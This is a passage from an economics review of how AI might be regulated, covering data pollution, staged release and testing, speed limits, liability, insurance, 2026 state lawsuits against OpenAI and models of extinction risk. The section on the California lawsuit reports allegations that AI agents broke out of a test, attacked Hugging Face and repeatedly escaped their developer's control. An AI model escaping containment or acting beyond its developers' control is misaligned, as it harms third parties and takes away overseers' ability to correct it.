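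Old text can't describe a programming tool that came out last year, though, so AI companies still need people to write about new things. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model of AI that pools what people know. In this model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. AI systems trained on one topic or community do improve it, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

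### Data pollution

The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar argued in *Data Pollution* (2018) that the law focuses on the wrong harm from data. Privacy law deals with what a company has done to the people whose data it holds, but data can also harm the public as a whole. For example, Facebook data may have helped political campaigners spread lies in the 2016 American election. The voters they persuaded could have been happy with their choice, so any harm would have fallen on everyone who had to live with the result.

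His other examples also involve people outside the deal. The fitness app Strava published a map of where its users exercised, and clusters of runners in empty desert revealed the locations of American military bases. Google scanned messages that people without Gmail accounts had sent to Gmail users. Someone who takes a DNA test reveals facts about relatives who never agreed to the test.

Ben-Shahar uses this to explain why people say in surveys that they value their privacy and then give away their data for almost nothing. If they mainly worry about what data does to society, they are being consistent, since one person's refusal would protect nobody. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it against the explanation that people don't understand what they are giving away.

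If he is right, some popular remedies won't reduce the harm. Paying people for their data moves money between two parties who pollute together, and gives neither a reason to pollute less. Better privacy notices protect only the person who reads them. Lawsuits fail as they did against smoke, because victims can't show whose data hurt them or by how much. He proposes the tools of environmental law: limits on collecting data, a tax on it, and liability for leaks. He accepts that data also brings large benefits, perhaps larger than the harm, but thinks companies already have good reasons to produce the benefits.

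### Putting a price on being left out

The TikTok and Instagram experiment described earlier shows how economists can price harm to people who don't use a product. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students how much they would need to be paid to leave a platform if other students were being paid to leave too. They also asked students about leaving on their own and about everyone leaving at once.

The researchers asked students how much money they would need to leave a platform on their own. They would then draw an amount at random and offer it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The group offer would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Students in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45 per cent, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

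The harm of being left out is the difference between how users value quitting a platform alone and how they value everyone quitting. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit, so being the only one off TikTok is $79 worse for that user than having no TikTok at all. For Instagram the figures are $47 and $6, a difference of $53. Students who didn't use the platforms gave more direct evidence. Among TikTok's non-users, 83 per cent would pay something to have it switched off, although they had nothing to give up.

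Students might just dislike technology companies, or enjoy the idea of their friends putting down their phones, so the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which hardly affect people who don't use them. Students valued the existence of map apps, and only 5 per cent would rather live in a world without them.

In this setting, a tax high enough to close both platforms would make students better off on average, so Bursztyn and colleagues think a smaller one could help too. The right rate is hard to find because each person who leaves helps non-users but makes the platform duller for those who stay. The experiment measured this effect: TikTok users wanted only $39 to leave when others were also being paid to leave. A partial ban may also fail. In a study of a ban on social media for teenagers, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) found that teenagers would stop only once about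 two-thirds of their peers had, and far fewer had stopped.

There are signs of a similar trap with AI. For *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain on what they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. According to Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI*, they would pay over 60 per cent more if 80 per cent of local teenagers used AI than if 20 per cent did. Some parents read about an experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20 per cent lower when later tested without it. These parents became more likely to support banning AI in schools, but were willing to pay just as much for the subscription. Ben-Shahar saw the same pattern in privacy, where people want a rule for everyone but see no point in holding back alone.

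The rise in what parents would pay doesn't measure the size of the harm. Parents may pay more because AI is more useful when classmates have it, or because a child without it falls further behind. Follow-up experiments suggest the reason is pressure to keep up, because news of other teenagers' use barely changed parents' opinion of AI's quality. Asking parents what they would pay for no teenager in the area to have AI, like the question about everyone leaving TikTok, would measure the harm from that pressure. Employers who buy AI only because their rivals have it could answer a similar question.

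The method would work much less well for the loss of shared knowledge, because programmers don't know which answers people would have written without AI. Four weeks is also too short, because knowledge already on the web stays useful for years. Switching off AI on one campus for a month would hardly change what its students could find on Stack Overflow, so even students who valued the site highly would have no reason to pay for the switch-off.

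## How should AI be regulated before its harms are known?

Taxing a harm requires an estimate of it, and nobody has a good estimate for a new technology. The British academic David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a government can change a technology cheaply but doesn't know what to change, and by the time it knows, change has become slow and expensive.

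The evidence against leaded petrol became strong only after most cars depended on it. The worry that we will act too late to control a technology goes back to at least 1872, when Samuel Butler wanted the rapid progress of machines "checked while we can still check it" (quoted in Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026, *Technology Speed Limits*).

Economists have recently modelled whether to wait or go ahead with AI. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm and whether people can reverse the decision afterwards.

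### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many industries, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. If a disaster comes, some of the industries using the new technology can't switch back. For example, it might be impossible to remove language models from secondary schools even after it became clear that students were learning less.

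People in this model learn only because time passes. Suppose μ is the chance that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming. Each year without a disaster then lowers μ by roughly

λ × μ × (1 − μ).

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to 8 per cent, and after 40 to 3 per cent. An industry should switch once its yearly gain from the new technology is larger than

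μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck),

where η is the chance that it can't go back. Industries where a disaster would do little damage should therefore switch early, and the others should follow as the risk falls.

In the example, a disaster does damage worth one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the new technology cannot stop using it. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every industry if the technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster.

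It seems odd that a better technology should spread more slowly. The reason is that damage grows with the technology's abilities, since a better tool for writing also writes better disinformation. A loss that starts at $1 a year and grows for ever at a rate of g is worth

1 ÷ (r − g)

today, where r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, that is $71 if the loss grows by 2.6 per cent a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Being stuck with the faster technology is therefore about seven times as bad. Waiting a few years costs little by comparison, because most of the benefits are far in the future. The result reverses if the damage is smaller than the industry's output. A stuck industry then still comes out ahead, and faster improvement is a reason to hurry.

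The 40 and 60 years depend heavily on guesses and are not forecasts. The starting risk of 20 per cent is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. The example also assumes that the new technology is no better than the old one on the first day, so early delay sacrifices almost no benefit. If it were 20 per cent better from the start, the same formula would have the first industries switching after about 3 years instead of 18, and the last after about 35 instead of 43. Adoption would still be gradual.

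Without regulation, companies switch to a new technology too early because they count only the damage that falls on themselves. A tax equal to the expected damage to everyone else corrects this. If a disaster would do damage worth four times an industry's output, and the industry's companies would bear half of it, the tax would start at 71 per cent of output for the slower-improving technology and five times output for the faster-improving one. The higher rate amounts to a ban.

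A single tax rate for all industries can delay adoption of a new technology but can't change the order in which industries adopt it, and the most dangerous industries may adopt it early. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms would adopt early. They suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a set date and leaving the others free to use it. The EU's AI Act similarly regulates AI according to the risk of each use.

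### Learning by using

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only through use, as he does in his model of rival technologies.

Suppose a technology is worth 100 per period if every industry uses it, and does 300 of harm per period if it turns out to be harmful. There are two equally weighted periods. If half of all industries use a harmful technology in the first period, people have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the harm.

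If the chance of harm is 35 per cent, using the technology everywhere for one period brings a benefit of 100 and an average harm of 105, a net loss of 5. But it also shows for certain whether the technology is harmful. If people can stop, they continue only if it is harmless, which is worth 65 on average in the second period, so rapid adoption gains 60 over the two periods. If they can't stop, using it everywhere loses 5 on average in each period, and the best they can do is start with 46 per cent of industries, which gains about 10.

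The table shows the share of industries that should adopt in the first period, both in this case and under learning by waiting. Under learning by waiting, a laboratory has a 60 per cent chance of detecting harm in that period whether or not anyone uses the technology.

| How people discover harm | Can they stop? | 25% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can't discover it | Either | 100% | 0% |
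| By using the technology | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using the technology | No | 75% | 46% |
| By waiting | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | No | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume the last row. Gans can recommend speed because he also considers cases where people learn by using the technology and can stop. Both arguments are logically sound, so the dispute is about which row describes AI, and that probably varies by use.

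Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial but has wider effects once everyone uses it. Expert testers might find out before release whether an AI model helps people break into computers, but they could hardly find out what it will do to schools.

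A technology's harm can last after people stop using it, as it did with lead. This strengthens the case for caution even if the technology is easy to give up.

Governments can influence these conditions by paying for better laboratory tests, or by funding research into rival designs before the leading one is too far ahead to replace. They can also prepare defences. For example, Gans suggests building a public archive of time-stamped historical records that nobody can alter, before convincing fakes become common. Defences reduce the harm, so there is less reason to rush a technology out in order to learn about it.

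### When the developer is more optimistic than the public

In practice, a company usually decides whether to release an AI system, and it may sincerely believe that the system is safer than other people think. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this case. (The same three economists produced the robot-tax model described earlier.)

In the short run of the model, the developer either releases its product to everyone or tests it on a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful the product is. In the long run, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product. The developer counts only the harm it suffers, while a planner acting for society counts the harm to everyone. The developer therefore releases some products that the planner would hold back.

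Suppose a million customers would each pay $100 per period for a licence, and the developer bears none of the harm. Society thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that each licence does $400 of harm to other people, and otherwise none, so society expects $200 of harm per licence. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent and expects $40.

A government could wait and charge the developer for the harm its product does. If the developer shared society's view of that harm, it would expect to pay $200 on each $100 licence and would not release to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that with shared beliefs this tax leads the developer to test and release exactly as society wants. But this developer expects to pay $40 and keep $60, so it sells to all million customers at once, even though society expects to lose $100 on each licence.

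The government could instead charge $200 in advance, based on its own estimate. That prevents an immediate full release, but the developer still has to choose the size of its test. Suppose a test on 500,000 people is certain to show whether the product is harmful, and a test on m people shows it with probability

√(m ÷ 500,000).

Each test licence costs society $100 on average. Learning that the product is safe would be worth $100 per customer later, and society thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that, so it expects to gain $50 per customer. The best test for society has 125,000 users. The developer also loses $100 on each test licence after tax, but it is 90 per cent sure the product will prove safe, so it expects to gain $90 per customer and tests on 405,000 users.

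A tax of $280 would bring this developer down to 125,000 users. A developer that put the chance of harm at 30 per cent would need a tax of $240, and one that agreed with society would need $200. The regulator can't see what a developer believes, and every developer would claim to be worried to get a lower tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-step rule. The regulator first decides whether an AI product can go straight to the public or needs a test, and caps the number of people in the test. It then uses the result to approve the product or order its withdrawal. In their example, the cap is 125,000 users.

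| Policy | Users in the first period | Society's expected gain over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | −$200 million |
| Tax on actual harm | 1,000,000 | −$50 million |
| Tax on expected harm ($200 a licence) | 405,000 | +$4.5 million |
| Test capped at 125,000, then approval | 125,000 | +$12.5 million |

The cap works because an optimistic developer always wants to go further than the regulator, so it will use its whole allowance and the regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic it is. A tax could have the same effect by confiscating all revenue from a test of the wrong size, but that would in effect be a cap. If society expected only $80 of harm from each $100 licence, the regulator would let the developer release immediately.

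The same rule works when the product also causes an internality, a harm to its users that they fail to take into account. Suppose each user unknowingly loses $30 through a bad habit. Informed buyers would pay only $70, but these buyers pay $100, so the developer has even more reason to release the product too widely.

Some early audiences doubted that companies would deliberately hold back a product to learn about its risks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its model Claude Mythos, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as the kind of limited release their model predicts. The example shows that a developer may test without being forced to. In their model, a developer does this when it would bear enough of the expected harm itself. A voluntary test may still be the wrong size for society, and the company still decides afterwards whether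 to release the product more widely.

### What testing and approval depend on

The $12.5 million gain assumes that the regulator's estimate is correct. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so their model can't show the regulator being too pessimistic. If the developer is right and the chance of harm is 10 per cent, the cap yields $52.5 million and the tax on actual harm yields $150 million. The cap is better in this example only if the true chance of harm is above about 34 per cent. A regulator may also be too lenient. Guerreiro and colleagues note that large companies can shape rules to suit themselves, and those companies would gain from tests that are easy for them to pass and expensive for smaller rivals.

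Tests also have to be informative. The model assumes that the harm seen in a short test equals the long-run harm on average, which isn't true of harm that builds up slowly. The committee that examined Ohio drivers and garage workers in 1925 in effect ran a short test of leaded petrol, and after a few months it found no good grounds for a ban. A test on 125,000 people would also miss harm that appears only when nearly everyone uses a product, such as the loss of public answers on Stack Overflow.

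Regulators already run limited tests of some products. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) describes how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first "regulatory sandbox" in 2016, where financial companies could try new products under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes. But a sandbox that offers relief from rules is not a compulsory test, and a company that is confident in its product and free to sell it anyway may never apply.

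Withdrawing a product has to be possible too. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that other people have downloaded. Switching a model off also has drawbacks. The legal and security website Lawfare argues that hundreds of millions of users have come to depend on commercial AI models, and that when Washington cuts off access, other governments learn not to rely on American AI. Many then turn to open Chinese models. Singapore's national model, for example, now builds on Qwen.

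If release can't be undone, Guerreiro and colleagues treat the decision as a single choice to allow or forbid a product, and allow only those whose expected benefit is larger than the expected harm. In the example, that means a ban. This is probably too strict, because people can still learn something useful about a larger release from a small one. In the version of Gans's model where people can't stop, a partial release was best at both levels of risk.

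### Limits that move with the evidence

The two-step rule changes the limit once, after the test, but AI companies release new models continually and learn things that regulators don't. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), looks for the policy with the best worst-case result when a regulator has no idea what a company will learn or how quickly. That policy is a hard cap on development, with no extra charge for each step below it.

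The company is keener to continue than society is, so if bad news makes it stop, society would want it to stop too. An extra charge below the cap would distort that decision. Good news is more dangerous, because it can encourage the company to continue when society would want it to stop. Suppose the next step in development gains the company and society 10 each, and a disaster would cost the company 100 and society 1,000. The company goes ahead if it thinks the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent, while society would want it to go ahead only if the chance is below 1 per cent. After a year without bad news, the company might reasonably lower its estimate from 8 per cent to 5, but society would still want it to stop.

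Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this slowly growing confidence can do unlimited damage in the worst case under many simpler policies, including a steady tax on each step of development. A hard cap prevents this. The regulator can raise the cap as it learns more, but only in response to its own beliefs, not the company's. A regulator without its own experts would therefore have to keep the cap where it is or raise it without good reason.

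Their 2026 paper adds learning by waiting to learning by using. The best policy is then an adaptive speed limit, which sets a cap for each period based on the evidence so far. In the model, a company can't reverse an expansion, so going slowly preserves the option to stop. Choosing to stay below the limit does no harm, because a company gives up profit only when it has a reason to wait, and that reason matters even more to society.

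A speed limit also helps make regulation credible. A regulator that announces strict rules may be tempted to relax them once the technology is in use, and companies that expect this will plan for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, among the policies with the best worst-case result, only the adaptive speed limit gives the regulator no reason to change its mind later. The proof doesn't show that the limit would survive elections or lobbying, because the regulator in the model cares only about society's welfare.

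Going slowly also gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws or doing safety research. But the model doesn't determine how fast is too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not yet caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This argument for learning by using AI systems would be weaker if the worst harms came from abilities they don't have yet.

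### Competition between countries

A government that requires tests may worry that other countries will get ahead. Chen Lian and Andreas Schaab (2026) study this in *Regulating AI in the Grip of International Competition*. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the paper shows how strategic behaviour between countries affects their incentives to regulate.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to test a new AI system or release it immediately. If only one releases early, it takes 30 units of business from the other. Each early release causes 40 units of harm, split equally between the two countries.

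| | The other country tests | The other country releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Your country tests** | 0 | −50 |
| **Your country releases** | +10 | −40 |

Each number is your country's gain or loss. Releasing is better for each country whatever the other does, so both release and each loses 40. If neither had released, neither would have lost anything. Governments face the same problem here that firms faced with factory smoke.

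The result depends on harm crossing the border. Suppose each country bore the full harm of 40 from its own release. A country that released would get −10 if the other tested and −40 if it didn't, while a country that tested would get 0 and −30. Each would therefore do better to test, whether or not the other did. This makes competition a weaker excuse for skipping tests when the harm stays within a country, such as damage to its schools, than when it spreads abroad, as a cyberattack might.

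Countries could agree on common tests. An article in ProMarket describes how governments may respond to clashing national rules with treaties or by recognising one another's decisions, and notes that companies may support this because it makes compliance cheaper. In the example, an agreement to test would save each country 40, but each would gain 10 by secretly breaking it. The agreement would last only if each country could check what the other had released. An early release to the public is much easier to detect than the use of a new model inside a company or an army.

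## Can liability and insurance price very large harms?

A government can also let AI companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage afterwards. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued for this in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed a slowdown in AI development. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes him telling them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

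Liability works like a corrective tax that a court collects after the event. If a product has a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 million of damage and the company that makes it must pay for all of it, the company's expected payment is $500,000, the same as the correct tax. The company, rather than an official, has to estimate the probability in advance, so liability deters too little if the company is more optimistic than everyone else.

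### What a court needs

A victim usually has to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would get a lung disease each year even without the factory there, and its smoke adds 300 cases. Each of the 1,300 patients can show only a 23 per cent chance that the smoke caused their disease, so the factory pays nothing. If the smoke added 1,100 cases, the chance would be 52 per cent, and the factory might have to pay all 2,100 patients.

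The parties to a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also dispute what caused the harm. The plaintiff says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

The victim must also identify the source of the harm, and a Pittsburgh family with soot on its curtains could not have known whose chimney it came from. In lead paint cases, local governments in California avoided this problem by suing for public nuisance, a harm to rights that the whole community shares. The courts ordered three companies that had promoted the paint to pay for cleaning up old houses, without determining whose paint was in which house. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, after nearly 20 years in court.

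Liability also depends on someone being alive and aware of the harm in time to sue. Children who breathed lead in the 1960s could not sue over IQ points they didn't know they had lost. Asbestos, a mineral once common in insulation, can take decades to cause cancer, and by then the company responsible may be unable to pay. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust that took over its claims later cut payments to a tenth of the claims' value or less.

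### Companies that can't pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that liability deters people less when they have too little money to pay for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 can't lose more than that, so a possible $100,000 judgment worries them no more than one for $30,000. Economists call such a person judgment-proof.

Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1,000 billion of damage. The expected cost is $10 billion. If the company that makes it is worth $100 billion, it can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected payment is only $1 billion. Even that is too high, because much of a company's value depends on the profits investors expect, and they would expect less after a disaster.

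This affects how much the company spends on safety. Suppose spending x billion dollars cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent ÷ (1 + x). A company worth y billion dollars, up to the size of the damage, will choose x to minimise its spending plus its expected payment:

x + 0.01 × y ÷ (1 + x).

The answer is x = √(0.01y) − 1, or nothing if that is negative.

| Company's worth ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ billion) | Chance of disaster | Spending plus expected damage ($ billion) |
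|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.5% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.32% | 5.3 |

Only the largest company does what is best for society, and the smallest does nothing at all.

The table is based on strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks reasonable, and Shavell found that this reduces the problem. Suppose the court expects $2.2 billion of safety spending. The company worth $400 billion would spend that and owe nothing, because if it spent only $1 billion, it would expect to pay another $2 billion in damages. Any company worth more than about $250 billion would do the same.

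But a company that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the remaining $3.2 billion of expected damage, so it may build systems that aren't worth building. The court also has to know what adequate care is, which is hard when AI companies disagree about it.

### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to make AI developers pay some of the cost of a disaster before it happens. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he argues that building the most advanced AI should count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite, which would make its developers strictly liable. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he adds punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss. A company whose AI caused a small harm would also pay for having risked a much larger one that nobody could have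 compensated.

In the example, the company worth $100 billion does not bear $9 billion of the expected cost. Suppose its system also has a 20 per cent chance of a near miss that does $100 million of damage. Courts could make the company bear that $9 billion by adding 9 ÷ 0.20 = $45 billion to the damages for the near miss. If the chance of a near miss were 5 per cent, the added damages would be $180 billion, which the company again could not pay.

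One objection is that a company might prevent the near misses without making a disaster any less likely. A filter that halved them would save this company $4.5 billion in expected damages even if it did nothing about the larger risk. Weil accepts this danger in a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and answers that the award should depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated. A developer would then pay far more for an AI agent that escaped from a test than for a chatbot that libelled someone. This makes sense in principle, but a jury would have to estimate how two probabilities are related when nobody can measure one of them.

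American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss would rarely be constitutional, and punitive damages of $45 billion would be 450 times the loss here. Weil says most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that the catastrophic risk is real or that the proposals are politically feasible, and few dispute the merits if the risk is real.

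Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability charges companies directly for the risks they impose on others. This argument is strong for harms a company can pay for, but for a trillion-dollar harm it depends on changes to liability law that no court has yet tried.

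### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover damages a company can't pay, but judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy it. In the example, full cover at a fair price costs $10 billion, and $9 billion of that pays for losses the company would never bear.

Governments can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that the effect on safety depends on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. If the company worth $100 billion had to carry $300 billion of cover, and its premium fell whenever it became safer, it would behave like the company worth $400 billion in the table. If the insurer couldn't tell how safe the company was, the premium wouldn't change, and the company would go on spending nothing on safety. Shavell also warns that such requirements can shut out companies with few assets,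 including some whose products are worth having. In AI, this could leave only the largest developers in business.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that major AI developers could afford the high premiums, and that an insurer with a lot to lose would have to study the risk seriously. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also expects insurers to act partly as regulators, though not to replace regulation. But insurers would still lack the money to pay a trillion-dollar claim. American property and liability insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of capital between them, and they also need it to cover fires, storms and car crashes.

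Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from company policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer can afford one large claim, but a fault in a model that thousands of companies use could produce thousands of claims at once.

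In 1986, American insurers began to exclude nearly all pollution from their standard policy for companies. Specialist insurers later sold separate pollution cover, and some insurers already sell narrow policies for AI errors. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 paper, still treats a sudden withdrawal of cover as a danger that government should prepare for.

### The nuclear pool

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses nuclear power as its model. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident. The owners of all the country's reactors then share the next $13 billion or so, roughly $140 million per reactor. The government deals with anything above that. According to the paper, the scheme gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and has made the government a modest profit.

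The pool gives every owner a reason to worry about everyone else's reactors. Suppose five AI companies, each worth $100 billion, agreed to pay up to their full value if any one of them caused a disaster. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, every company would expect to pay about $5 billion, compared with $1 billion without the agreement. Only $1 billion of that would depend on its own safety, so the agreement wouldn't lead it to take more care with its own systems. But it would want to inspect its rivals, and it could judge their safety work more easily than a court could.

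The main objection is that the industry pays nothing for losses above the cap, so the public bears the largest risks without compensation. Under the nuclear limits, AI companies would pay about $13.5 billion of a $1 trillion disaster. The cap made sense when a power company's assets were small, as in Shavell's example of a utility with $100 million that could cause billions in losses. A company worth $100 billion would lose less under such a cap than without one, so it would take less care. A cap for AI would therefore have to be far higher than the nuclear one.

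The government could charge companies a fee for the risk above the cap. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that governments already bear this risk without charging for it, since they can't credibly promise to abandon the victims of a major disaster. But it points out that an agency setting the fee would know much less about the danger than the companies paying it.

### The lawsuits of 2026

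American states have begun suing AI companies without waiting for a disaster, and OpenAI is their main target.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main legal theories | What the court could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | Deceptive practices, public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight |
| Eight other states | 14 October | False claims of safety, misuse of children's data | Penalties, and no self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that it is aligned with human values |
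| Four nonprofits | 12 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | No further development of the most advanced models |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Penalties, and removal of the danger |

The eight states suing OpenAI filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Texas also sued in October under its consumer protection laws. These states are following an approach that worked against social media companies. Meta had just agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

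Florida's request to restrict new models was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida made the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but the heads of the largest companies were calling for a slowdown in the same month.

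Most of the state cases concern what OpenAI told its customers. This makes them easier to win, because a state can prove that a company misled people without proving that its product caused a particular injury. For the same reason, the penalties don't have to match the harm.

California's case is closer to what Weil has in mind. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, for two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the maximum penalty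 for 80 of them would be $200,000. If it counted each misled user instead, the maximum for a million users would be $2.5 billion. Neither figure depends on the chance that an escaped agent does something far worse.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Their complaint quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger of catastrophe. It calls five practices unlawful, including AI that improves itself and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the case by 13 November. The same article mentions another lawsuit accusing several of the same companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

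A court can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, and the order works even if the company couldn't pay for the damage. But to issue it, a judge has to decide whether the benefits of more advanced AI are worth the risk.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models the worst case, human extinction, for which no compensation is possible. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each year of use. People can stop using it at any time and keep the income they have gained.

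Using AI for another year brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and a loss worth 1 per cent of the value of a year of life. Estimates of the value of a statistical life suggest that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. The loss is then 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so it makes sense to continue. As people get richer, though, extra income matters less to them compared with staying alive, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

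How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If income doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3.

| γ | Years of using AI | Income multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

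The same facts about AI can therefore justify accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction or running only a very short experiment, depending on γ, which describes people's preferences. The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2 per cent instead of 1, the first year would bring an expected loss worth 12 per cent of consumption and a gain of only 10 per cent, so nobody should start, whatever γ is.

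Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI makes their lives longer, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra income does. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80 might accept up to a 50 per cent chance of death. But this calculation includes only people already alive. Anyone born later would lose a whole life if the gamble failed, and many people would think it wrong to ignore them.

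Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), considers what safety is worth, leaving aside whether to stop. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If the spending removed the whole risk, that value, spread over 10 to 20 years, would justify spending roughly 5 to 10 per cent of national income a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a death risk of about 0.3 per cent.

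The weakest assumption is that the spending works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth only a tenth as much. Jones still concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of output a year can be justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, that is about $300 billion. Liability gives companies little reason to spend on that scale, since even the trillion-dollar company in the earlier example spent only $2.2 billion.

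## What could a tax on AI be levied on?

Sulphur dioxide pollution has an obvious unit to tax, the ton, because each ton does damage and a power company can both meter its emissions and reduce them. AI has no such unit, so a government has to choose a tax base, meaning what the tax is charged on. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres alone, along with taxes on chips, data, AI products, automation and ordinary business income.

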